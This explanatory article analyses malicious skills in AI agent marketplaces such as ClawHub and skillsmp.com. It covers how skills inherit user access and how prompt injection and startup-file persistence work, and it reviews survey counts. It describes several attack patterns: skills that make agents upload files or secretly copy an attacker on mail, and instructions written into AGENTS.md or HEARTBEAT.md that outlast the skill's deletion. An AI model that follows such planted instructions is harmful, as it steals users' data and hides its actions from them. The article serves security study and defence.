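# Malicious skills in AI agent marketplaces: how they spread and why they gain the user's access

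## What agent skills are and how they reach an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running commands, editing files or sending mail. Users extend their agents with skills, which are packages of written instructions and often scripts. Most skills are written by strangers, who share them through public marketplaces. A malicious skill is one built to harm or exploit the person who installs it. The attacker does not have to break in, because a skill can use the files, tools and credentials (passwords, keys, logged-in sessions) that the user has already given the agent access to.

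Skills reached a wide public through OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and it passes each request to an outside language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit OpenClaw Foundation would look after the project. By early March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Version 2.0 followed on August 30.

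### The parts of a skill

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025, about a month before OpenClaw appeared, for its own products, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill is at its simplest a folder that holds one text file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes its purpose, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts.

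An agent loads a skill in stages, because a model can take in only so much text at a time and every word costs money to process. When the agent starts, it puts only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. The model compares each request with those descriptions, and if one seems relevant, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only when the task requires them. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, the agent opens the file on form-filling only when there is a form to fill in.

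An agent can run a skill's scripts without reading them. The PDF skill, for example, includes a small program that lists the fields in a form, and only the program's output comes back to the model.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that no mechanism verifies that a skill's instructions keep to the purpose stated in its description. The skill's author writes that description, and the model uses it to decide whether to open the skill.

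Other companies quickly adopted the format. Anthropic published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025, and later handed its maintenance to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Li and colleagues count several dozen products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Mitra et al. (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* and found some form of skills system in nine, with growing agreement on the SKILL.md format and the folder where skills are stored. This lets both honest and malicious authors write one skill for many agents.

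### How skills differ from tools on a server

Before skills, agents could gain abilities in other ways. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran entirely on the plugin maker's servers and had to be reviewed before publication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 and still widely used, connects an agent to a server that offers a fixed list of operations. For example, a weather server might offer one operation, "get forecast", which takes a city name. The agent sends a structured request, and the server runs the operation and returns the answer.

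A skill has no server of its own. *@skills* (2026) describes it as "a folder of text the agent simply reads". A weather skill, for example, is a page of advice on how to look up a forecast, which the agent follows using its own tools on whatever machine it runs on. In practice, the distinction between skills and MCP servers is less clear. Li and colleagues note that some MCP servers also run on the user's computer with the user's access. Some companies also mix approaches. Cloudflare, Expo, Stripe and Sentry each supply a command-line program with a skill that explains how to use it. Still, an MCP server has to declare its operations in a form that software can check, while a skill's instructions can include anything the agent is able to do.

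### A weather skill from publication to first use

Steinberger's *Weather* is a very simple skill. Its text, which OpenClaw shows on the skill's page, lists two free forecast services, sample requests for each, and a few tips, including that airport codes work in place of city names. The skill contains no scripts and requires no passwords or keys.

The skill is on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. An author publishes a skill by signing in and uploading its folder from the command line, and ClawHub stores it as a new version that nobody can alter. Anyone may publish, but according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, every release is subject to upload rules, automated checks, user reports and moderator action, and ClawHub can hide or block a release that fails.

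So a program makes the first check. In April 2026 the listing for *Weather* carried "benign" verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, and from OpenClaw's own scanner. OpenClaw's scanner had compared the skill's stated purpose with its instructions and looked for requests to read unrelated files or obtain credentials. It found one small, harmless discrepancy. SKILL.md lists curl, a common program for fetching web addresses, as a requirement, while the registry's record lists no required programs. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, ClawHub looks especially for gaps between what a skill declares and what it appears to do. A skill that needs an access key, for example, should declare it in SKILL.md so that users can see the requirement before they install the skill.

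Next, a user searches the site and finds the listing, which shows the skill's author, version history, scan results and download count. Other users can provide a second check through stars, comments and reports, but few do. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected every ClawHub listing visible in June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Even a star is weak evidence, since it does not show that anyone read the skill. *Weather*, with 129,000 downloads by April, is far better known than most skills. The top tenth of skills accounts for nearly half of all downloads.

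Installation takes one command, which copies the folder into the agent's workspace. There is less automatic checking at this stage. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 describes a built-in scanner for dangerous code, but it covers the extra programs a skill may need. The ordinary command for installing a skill downloads the folder without using this scanner. Mitra et al. record that OpenClaw also verifies where packages from ClawHub came from, but this doesn't establish what a skill does. The project advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them first. Reading *Weather* takes a minute, but a skill with several scripts, each of which may fetch more code from elsewhere, takes much more work, and users aren't required to do it.

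In the next session, the skill's name and description appear in the agent's prompt. When the user asks whether it will rain in London, the model selects *Weather*, and the agent reads SKILL.md, sends a request to the forecast service and reports the answer. Nobody reviews the instructions between the agent reading them and acting on them, unless the user has set the agent to ask before running commands. The forecast service's reply is also text from a stranger that goes straight to the model.

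After a user installs a skill, its author can publish new versions, which ClawHub scans and the user can fetch with an update command. Li and colleagues observe that the approval a user gives at installation attaches to the skill's identity and carries over to later content, so a user who read and accepted a harmless text may later run a different one. Copies of a skill also stay on users' machines and in other people's repositories after it is taken off the marketplace.

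### The marketplaces and Moltbook

How much checking a skill has undergone depends on where the user found it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three scanners at ClawHub: its own, one from the chipmaker NVIDIA and one from the Chinese internet company Tencent. It lists three more at skills.sh, all run by outside security firms, and reports none at skillsmp.com. Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces impose no mandatory security review, but that is too strong for ClawHub, at least if automated scanning counts as review.

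These sites have grown fast. ClawHub, which belongs to the OpenClaw project, had 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July, by Xiong and Zhang's count. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 in work published in November. The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, a directory for about twenty agents. Its front page, *The Agent Skills Directory*, showed a total of 1,522,971 in September. The site was already running in January 2026, when it carried the same weather skill. The largest index is skillsmp.com, with over four million skill files. The totals are hard to compare because a ClawHub listing is a package that someone chose to publish there, while an index of files may include many copies of the same skill.

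Moltbook is an internet forum where agents post, comment and vote, while humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10. Most of its members run on OpenClaw. In June the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which it had linked about 207,000 to a verified human owner. The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many people take part, since data leaked in February showed 1.5 million agents registered to just 17,000 owners. Moltbook is relevant to skills because one person's agent reads what another person's agent has written there, including recommendations.

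### Startup files and scheduled check-ins

An agent normally loads a skill's full instructions only when a request calls for them, but some other files are loaded in every session. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists several that the program inserts into the prompt at the start of each new session. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions and notes to remember, SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and limits, and other files record the agent's name and facts about the user. Anthropic says that Claude Code likewise loads a file called CLAUDE.md in every session, but loads a skill's full text only when the skill is used.

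These startup files are ordinary text files in the agent's workspace. The user can edit them, and so can the agent, using its file tools. A skill that gets the agent to add a line to AGENTS.md can therefore influence later sessions in which the skill isn't used.

The second standing feature is the scheduled check-in, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. The program gives the agent a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, without waiting for a message from the user. The documented standard prompt for that turn instructs the agent to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it strictly. A typical checklist has the agent look for urgent mail or upcoming meetings. If nothing needs attention, the agent sends back a fixed acknowledgement and the user sees nothing.

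Agents also use check-ins to keep up with Moltbook. Irregular, an AI security company, explains in *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* that an agent joins the forum by adding a task to its checklist to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. The agent then collects text from strangers several times a day, possibly while its owner is asleep. Irregular is particularly worried that the agent can also edit the checklist. If a hostile post leads the agent to copy an instruction into HEARTBEAT.md, the agent will read that instruction at every later check-in, when it will appear to come from the owner.

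### Terms from computer security

The attack in the last example is a prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent will read so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives the user's requests and the web pages, emails or files it fetches as one run of text, with no reliable marker of which instructions it should follow.

The remaining terms are older than language models. An infostealer is malware that collects passwords, keys, session data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker. A trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one so that victims install it themselves. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something victims already get from a source they trust, such as a code library, an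 update or a marketplace package, and the tampered version reaches them through the usual distribution channel.

A malicious skill can fit several of these descriptions, and it doesn't need to contain any code. Yang and colleagues describe a skill for summarising tables whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's table to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. That skill is a trojan written in plain English. It would become a worm only if the agents that ran it also passed it on to other agents without further work by the attacker.

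## Why an installed skill can use everything the agent can use

Through inherited access, a skill can use every file, tool and credential open to the agent that loads it. The table-summarising skill can upload its user's data without exploiting a security flaw because the agent can already read the table and connect to the network. A skill can use this access through code that the computer runs or text that the model follows. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw, calls these executable functionality and behavioural guidance.

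### Scripts run under the user's account

When an agent runs a skill's script, the operating system gives the script the same rights as the account the agent runs under. On a personal computer, that is usually the user's own account, so the script can open almost any file the user can, even if a stranger wrote it. Phones are stricter, since an app needs the user's permission before it can read contacts or photos.

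*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "ambient authority", a term from older security research. The script doesn't need separate permission to read configuration files that hold cloud keys, read environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords), or use the network.

A skill can also read the agent's own credentials. According to OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained catalogue of possible attacks, OpenClaw stores access tokens on disk as plain text. The only protection the catalogue lists is file permissions, which keep out other accounts on the machine but not a script that runs as the owner.

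The model is poor at monitoring scripts because it normally receives only their output. Chen and colleagues found a skill called *weather-data-fetcher* that was described as providing forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an address the attacker controlled.

### Skill text enters the same context as the user's requests

A skill with no scripts can still reach the same files, because the model reads the skill's instructions and carries them out with the agent's tools.

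Malicious skills exploit the weakness behind prompt injection, which is that the model can't reliably tell who wrote which instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, coined the term and explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that it is named after SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents through separate channels, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Li and colleagues point out that the skill format has no such second channel.

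OpenClaw wraps text from web pages and emails in markers and adds a notice that the content is untrusted, though it still rates the remaining risk as high because the model may ignore the notice. When *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traced the loading code for skills in March, OpenClaw read SKILL.md from disk and passed the raw text into the model's context without markers or a notice. A warning would probably do little there, since a skill consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

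Li and colleagues add that the skill specification gives an active skill the standing of an operator (whoever sets the agent up) rather than that of outside material. If a skill's instruction conflicts with the user's request, the outcome depends on the model and the program running it.

The description in the header of SKILL.md goes into the prompt of every session, so an instruction hidden there reaches the model even if the user never uses the skill. The header therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. Li and colleagues observe that checking it matters more than checking the body of the file.

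### What is missing at each trust boundary

In security, a trust boundary is a point where material passes from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, so a system should check it there. A skill crosses several of these boundaries between leaving a stranger's computer and running commands on the user's machine.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A stranger's folder becomes part of the agent | An approval that covers only the version the user accepted |
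| Skill | A short description brings in instructions of any kind | A binding limit on what the skill may do |
| Context | Text from the user, skills, web pages and mail joins one prompt | A separate channel for instructions |
| Tool | The model's choice becomes a command on the computer | In OpenClaw's default setup, isolation or a request for permission |
| Startup files | Text written by any tool or script becomes a standing instruction | A reliable record of who wrote each line |

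OpenClaw draws its own five boundaries differently, around messaging channels, sessions, tool execution, external content and the marketplace. Under this scheme, a skill passes its last dedicated check at ClawHub, and no boundary separates an installed skill from the agent. The February 2026 draft of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rated the remaining risk from malicious skills as critical. By July the project had lowered the rating to high because scanning at the marketplace had improved, but the later version still states that skills run "with agent privileges and no execution sandboxing". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

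An update can change a skill after the user has decided to install it. OpenClaw acknowledges that an automatic update may fetch a malicious version before ClawHub has finished reviewing it.

Li and colleagues use set notation to describe a "consent gap" in skills. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* the set of actions that the skill declares. The user approves *D*, plus whatever else they happened to read in the files, but the skill receives *A*. Every installed skill can therefore use the undeclared actions, *A* \ *D*, in every later session.

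The format has a field where an author can list the tools a skill may use, but the specification doesn't require programs to enforce it. Claude Code considers the list when it authorises tools. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read the field. Li and colleagues argue that such a declaration can be worse than none, because a user may install a skill while relying on a restriction that has no effect.

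### A worked example with five credentials

Suppose an agent holds five credentials, for mail, a calendar, a code repository, a cloud account and a payment service. Its user has installed ten skills. Six need one credential each, and the other four, like the weather skill, need none.

The work therefore requires six skill-credential pairings. Because every skill inherits the agent's access, each one can use every credential, for a total of 10 × 5 = 50 pairings. The other 44, or 88%, serve no purpose for the user.

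An eleventh skill that needs no credential still adds five pairings to the surplus, and a sixth credential adds one pairing for every installed skill. If one of the original ten skills is malicious, it can reach all five credentials, whereas it could reach at most one if each skill had only the access it needed.

These numbers measure what skills could use. Honest skills leave the pairings they don't need unused, and the calculation assumes that all five credentials are stored where the agent's tools can reach them. According to OpenClaw's August release notes, *v2026.8.1*, the program can now send some protected credentials to supported services without showing them to the model. That makes those credentials harder to copy, but if the agent can still use one to send mail, a skill may be able to get the agent to do so.

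### The confused deputy

Programs were using their authority for the wrong person long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a protected system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

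The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and there were legitimate reasons to write output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

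Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use its own token for the statistics. A user without a token for the billing file could not have given the compiler one.

An agent is a deputy in this sense, because it holds its user's authority and also reads text from people who have none. Irregular calls an OpenClaw agent that acts on a hostile post a "hijacked deputy". The comparison fits a skill's text better than its scripts. A malicious script doesn't have to confuse anything, since the user gives it authority by running it. Hardy briefly mentions that case as the companion problem of Trojan horses.

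Both problems come from how access is set up, and Hardy's remedy also applies to skills. In the example above, a calendar skill would receive a token that gives access only to the calendar. The hard part is deciding what access each skill needs when its author has never had to declare it.

### The lethal trifecta and persistent memory

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. The attacker uses that text to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it.

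Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which at the time combined all three. It could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, or proposed code changes, which an attacker could use to expose what the agent had read. Users often assemble the same combination from separate skills without noticing. A mail skill supplies private data, a web-reading skill supplies text from strangers, and a messaging skill can send data out, though all three skills may be legitimate. A malicious skill is itself the attacker's text, so the attacker needs only private data and a way to send it out, which most useful agents already have.

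Willison expected little help from vendors. A company can fix leaks in its own product, and Willison says most have done so promptly, but it can't control what users connect to each other. In 2025 Willison advised users to avoid the combination. The advice is sound, but following it means giving up at least one of the three parts, and someone who wants a personal assistant usually wants all of them.

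The rule covers only data theft. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions to delete files or spend money does damage without sending out any secrets. Irregular therefore broadens the three conditions to authority, exposure to outside influence, and the ability to act.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. The security company argues that an attack no longer has to succeed when the agent reads it. An attacker could send several harmless-looking fragments over days or weeks, and the agent could save them to memory, where they could later combine into an instruction. The company adds that OpenClaw stored user commands, web text and skill output in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each.

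Memory isn't a condition in the same sense as the other three, since an agent without it can still leak data within a single session. Memory allows an attack to continue across sessions. The company says an attacker's instruction could be assembled from stored fragments, but reports no case of this. A skill can persist more simply by writing a complete instruction into a startup file.

### Influence that remains after the user deletes a skill

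Suppose a user installs a skill for formatting reports. While running the skill, the agent adds an instruction to AGENTS.md to send a copy of every report to an outside address. The agent reads AGENTS.md at startup, so the instruction applies even if the user never uses the skill again. If the user later becomes suspicious and deletes the skill's folder, the instruction remains in AGENTS.md and the agent reads it the next time it starts.

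That sequence requires no unusual access. Some legitimate skills write to these files in normal use. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) presents a security skill called Aegis4All, which writes protective rules into AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md or MEMORY.md so that the rules persist. A malicious author can use the same method. ClawWorm, an experimental worm covered in a later section, also depends on changing these files.

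Li and colleagues conclude that removing a malicious skill doesn't by itself repair the damage, because the agent cannot tell lines the user wrote from lines a skill inserted. They cite the security company Snyk, which advises users to inspect these files after installing a skill from an untrusted source. The advice is good, but it assumes users remember what the files contained before.

Besides startup files, attackers can use scheduled jobs and settings files. OpenClaw has a tool for creating scheduled jobs, which keep running after the conversation that created them ends. Li and colleagues describe a flaw that Check Point Research found in Claude Code, in which a malicious code repository could add settings that ran commands before the user was asked whether to trust the repository.

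OpenClaw rates tampering with an agent's configuration as only a medium risk because it requires local access. This rating seems too low for skills, since a skill's script running on the user's computer already has local access. OpenClaw stops the agent's built-in configuration tool from changing most settings, including those that control permission to run commands. But a script with the user's rights could edit the settings file directly, and OpenClaw's *Security* page advises treating anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator.

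### Accidental leaks and theft in a sample of 17,022 skills

Chen and colleagues measured how often skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on skillsmp.com as of February 12, 2026.

The team first searched each skill's text and code for terms connected with credentials, such as the opening characters of common access keys, and set aside the skills that contained none, about half the sample. Closer analysis of the rest left 3,156 candidates in which a credential might reach an unsafe place, such as a log or a network request.

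The team then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that leaks could be traced. In the ordinary condition, the agent received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. In the hostile condition, the outside material that the skill read also contained an instruction to reveal the credentials. The researchers ran each condition three times and flagged a skill if signs of a leak appeared in two of the ordinary runs or in any of the hostile ones.

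This flagged 1,427 skills, which three of the researchers reviewed by hand. They cleared 907 because those skills had sent a credential to a destination that they openly declared and needed to contact. Of the remaining 520 (3.1% of the sample), they judged 437 careless and 83 malicious, a ratio of about five to one.

Most of the accidental leaks came from debugging. Programmers often have a program print its internal values while they test it, and forget to remove the line before publishing. In ordinary software the output appears on a screen or in a log, but an agent passes it to the model, so any secret in it enters the conversation. This pattern affected 352 of the 437 skills with accidental leaks. Some of those 352 were also among the 107 skills whose published files contained a password or key. Publishing these credentials mainly endangers their owner, often the skill's author, and has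 little to do with the access a skill inherits from its user.

The malicious skills did more than steal passwords. The most common pattern, found in 55 of the 83, was code that let an attacker run commands remotely on the user's machine. Disguised code was next, in 34 skills. The researchers classified 16 skills as directly compromising credentials and 10 as sending out other data. The categories overlap because over a third of the malicious skills combined several methods.

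Chen and colleagues report that 89.6% of the affected skills are exploitable during normal use. But this counts any skill that prints a secret into the model's context, as 394 of the 520 did. An attacker would still need to get that secret out of the conversation, for example through a prompt injection. The team found 68 skills, or 13.1% of those affected, that sent credentials to an attacker's address.

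The study probably missed some cases. Its first filter relied on credential-related terms, so a skill that fetched its harmful code from elsewhere might have passed as clean. Each test environment ran for at most two minutes, and the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth. All the skills came from a single index, so the 3.1% figure may not hold for ClawHub or skills.sh.

The findings nonetheless support the argument about the two routes, because in 76.3% of the affected skills a reviewer had to read the text and the code together to find the problem. In a typical case, the skill's instructions had the agent pass a user's credential to a function, and the code then sent it to an undeclared destination. Of the 520 skills, 437 came from authors who were not malicious.

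After the researchers reported their results, skillsmp.com removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where the published files contained a key. However, credentials that authors had deleted from their own repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

### What current agents restrict by default

An agent that strictly used existing sandboxes, permission prompts and tool lists would not give a skill all the access described above. How much access a skill inherits therefore depends on the agent's settings, and because many users never change them, the defaults matter most.

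By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without prompts and with sandboxing off, according to its page *The trust boundary* as it stood in September 2026. A diagram in the project's threat model labels a Docker sandbox as the default, but that conflicts with this page and with the *Security* page, which describes sandboxing as something the user has to turn on.

OpenClaw defends this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user. That is a reasonable basis for deciding who may send the agent messages, but it is less convincing for skills, which the trusted user didn't write. OpenClaw says users should treat skill folders as trusted code, which leaves the person installing a skill to judge whether it is safe.

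Users who turn on the sandbox get much tighter limits. The standard Docker version has no network connection, runs without administrator rights and cannot write to its own system files. By default, it keeps tools out of the agent's real workspace, where the startup files are, and OpenClaw blocks connections to folders that commonly hold credentials. The *Security* page also describes an elevated mode that runs commands outside the sandbox.

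The August release added a choice of four access levels for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full. It also tied approvals more closely to what the user saw. If a user approves a command that runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed before running it, although other code the script depends on may have changed. Existing sessions without an access level keep their earlier, looser settings.

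At least one change has increased access. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for another version warn that when several agents run on one installation, those with the relevant tools can now read and search one another's conversations unless the person running them sets limits. These conversations may include other users' transcripts. A skill loaded by one of these agents could inherit the same access.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which the program decides on permissions itself instead of asking the user each time. It began as a research preview that developers had to switch on. Later in 2026 it became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code can also isolate files and network access, but that the skill specification doesn't require it. The same skill can therefore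 run in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full rights under Claude Code.

Irregular points out that even a strict sandbox, which isolates an agent from the computer, doesn't limit what the agent can do with credentials the user has given it. A sandboxed agent with a working mail token can still send mail in the user's name, and so can a skill that directs the agent. Irregular recommends combining isolation with narrow, short-lived credentials and explicit approval for sensitive actions. The section on defences covers how well such limits work in tests.

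## How many malicious skills there are: counts from public marketplaces

The 83 malicious skills that Chen and colleagues found made up about 0.5% of their sample. Other surveys from 2026 found shares from 0.16% to nearly 20%. The low figures come from very large indexes of public code, and the high ones from ClawHub in early February, when attackers were filling the still small marketplace with malware.

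### ClawHub in early February 2026

Koi Security published one of the first counts at the start of February. It checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (11.9%) malicious. Most belonged to a campaign known as ClawHavoc, whose skills included instructions for users to install malware presented as required software.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2, 2026) covers just over 3,016 OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal used a language model to read each skill in full and summarise any risky behaviour. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, but VirusTotal warned that many of these were merely careless, with passwords left in the code or commands run unsafely. One ClawHub account had 314 skills, all malicious, which would make up about 10% of the skills analysed.

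Bitdefender, another security company, reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious. Straiker, an AI security company, classified 71 of 3,505 ClawHub skills (2.0%) as malicious and another 73 as high-risk.

In Snyk's survey, the count depends heavily on whether it includes every skill with a critical issue or only those confirmed as malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, scanned every skill ever hosted on ClawHub up to February 3 and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, for a reported total of 3,984. Their scanners, which combine fixed rules with language models, found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%). The team then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious.

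Only about one in seven of the skills with a critical issue was confirmed as malware. The most common critical finding on ClawHub was a suspicious download, which appeared in 10.9% of skills. An attacker might include one to deliver malware, but an honest author might also link to a program from a little-known source. The 13.4% figure includes both cases, so it is not the share of skills that are malicious.

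All 76 confirmed skills had set off the scanners for malicious code and suspicious downloads. This is weak evidence of how much the scanners miss, because the team picked those skills from the ones the scanners had flagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect their total to be too low, since attackers kept uploading new batches. At least eight of the confirmed skills were still available on ClawHub when the team published.

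Snyk's count of 76 confirmed skills is hard to reconcile with the 314 that VirusTotal attributed to a single account a day earlier. Snyk counted each combination of author and skill name once, regardless of how many versions existed. VirusTotal's 314 may include several versions of the same skills, which would explain part of the gap. Manual confirmation probably explains some of the rest, but the published figures don't confirm either explanation.

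The Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills across ClawHub's upload history, the largest early count. That total includes skills the marketplace had already removed, so it is a reasonable measure of how much attackers uploaded, but not of the share of available skills that were malicious on a given day.

### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used a stricter standard for calling a skill malicious. They required behavioural verification, meaning evidence of what the skill did when it ran, and signs that the harm was intentional.

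In January 2026 the team collected 73,193 skills from skillsmp.com and 25,187 from skills.rest, two sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories. The total of 98,380 adds the two counts, so it may count a skill listed on both sites twice. The team did not collect skills from ClawHub.

The researchers first searched the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads access keys or downloads and runs a program. Because harmful instructions in prose can be worded in many ways, they also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read each SKILL.md for attempts to override the user or hide instructions. These two checks left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.

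They then ran every candidate for up to 60 seconds at a time in an isolated environment with decoy credentials, much as Chen and colleagues did. They tried each skill's documented functions with several inputs while recording network traffic and file access. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending out a decoy key, contacting an undeclared address or unpacking hidden code.

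Two of the researchers each reviewed all 762 skills independently, and a skill was confirmed only if both considered it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools that look alarming when they run, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's security.

Liu and colleagues report that their method is 99.6% precise, meaning that almost everything it labels malicious is malicious. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the malicious examples in the test came from the 157 skills the method had already confirmed. The marketplaces provided better evidence when they reviewed the reports and eventually removed or delisted all 157 skills.

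### What the confirmed skills contained

The team found 632 problems in the 157 skills, about four per skill. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, and only 8.5% were in executable code. A scanner that checks only scripts would miss most of these problems.

Many of the problems in SKILL.md are ordinary commands written into the instructions, not attempts to manipulate the model. The most common problem overall, with 159 instances, was downloading and running outside code. The team's four categories for attacks through instructions cover 209 problems in total. Even if all of those were in SKILL.md, the other 323 of its 532 problems would be something else.

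Liu and colleagues divide the attackers into two types. "Data Thieves" rely on downloading and running outside code, usually to steal credentials. "Agent Hijackers" try to override the agent's instructions and control what it does. For example, one email skill instructed the agent to copy the attacker on messages without asking or telling the user. The researchers classified 110 skills as Data Thieves and 16 as Agent Hijackers. Another eight combined both methods, and the remaining 23 used neither.

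One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. The actor imitated 85 brands in fields from finance to healthcare, using a template with 26 identical lines. In the template, the actor assured users that their credentials would never be transmitted, but the skills' instructions downloaded and ran outside code.

This actor also accounts for 58.5% of the 632 problems, so the 84.2% figure partly reflects one template. The division into two types also partly reflects this actor's skills. At least 83 of the 85 skills downloaded and ran outside code, and only eight skills in the collection combined that with overriding the agent's instructions, so at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from this actor. Both methods exist, but the study has too few independent attackers to show that attackers in general choose one or the other.

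The actor's 85 template skills also raised the rate for skillsmp.com, where all of them were found. The share of skills confirmed as malicious was 0.19% on skillsmp.com and 0.08% on skills.rest. Without the template skills, the skillsmp.com share falls to 0.07%.

Most of the malicious skills did not have odd names or heavily disguised code. A calculator skill gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Another was a 484-line copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, to which the attacker had added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files as a "backup". The researchers found at least one function that users could not have guessed from the description in 115 of the 157 skills.

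### How many cases the test could have missed

A skill that waits for a certain date, or runs its harmful code only on a company's server, would probably do nothing suspicious in a 60-second test. Liu and colleagues therefore reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 4.9% to be legitimate security tools and 1.9% to be attacks that the test missed because they needed more than one session. The other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that runs only under conditions absent from the test.

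If the sample is representative, the missed attacks would add about 78 skills and raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. If all the dormant code were malicious too, the total would be about 4,085 skills, or 4.2% of the collection.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the dormant code is malicious. It calls the code "dormant malware" in one appendix, but in another it describes the number of dormant threats among the unconfirmed candidates as unknown. The second position is easier to defend. The initial search flagged things that legitimate programs do constantly, such as reading an access key from the computer's settings, and code that runs only under certain conditions is also common. The researchers also found that most of the 605 skills rejected after the test were benign, despite behaving suspiciously. The true figure for the candidates is probably much closer to 0.24% than to 4.2%.

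Neither number covers the 94,093 skills that the initial search did not flag. If 1% of those were malicious, that would add 941 skills, six times the number confirmed. The researchers examined 150 unflagged skills to use as harmless examples in their precision test. They replaced 12 because the two reviewers disagreed about them, which suggests that careful readers can't always tell whether a skill is malicious.

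Chen and colleagues' study also used skillsmp.com and found a rate of 0.49%, about two and a half times the 0.19% that Liu and colleagues found there. Chen and colleagues used a later snapshot, taken in February after the index had more than doubled in size, and ran their tests for longer.

### Larger counts later in the year

The security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It flagged around 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (0.33%) as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The malicious share falls between the shares reported by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which makes a rate of a few per thousand more believable for large collections.

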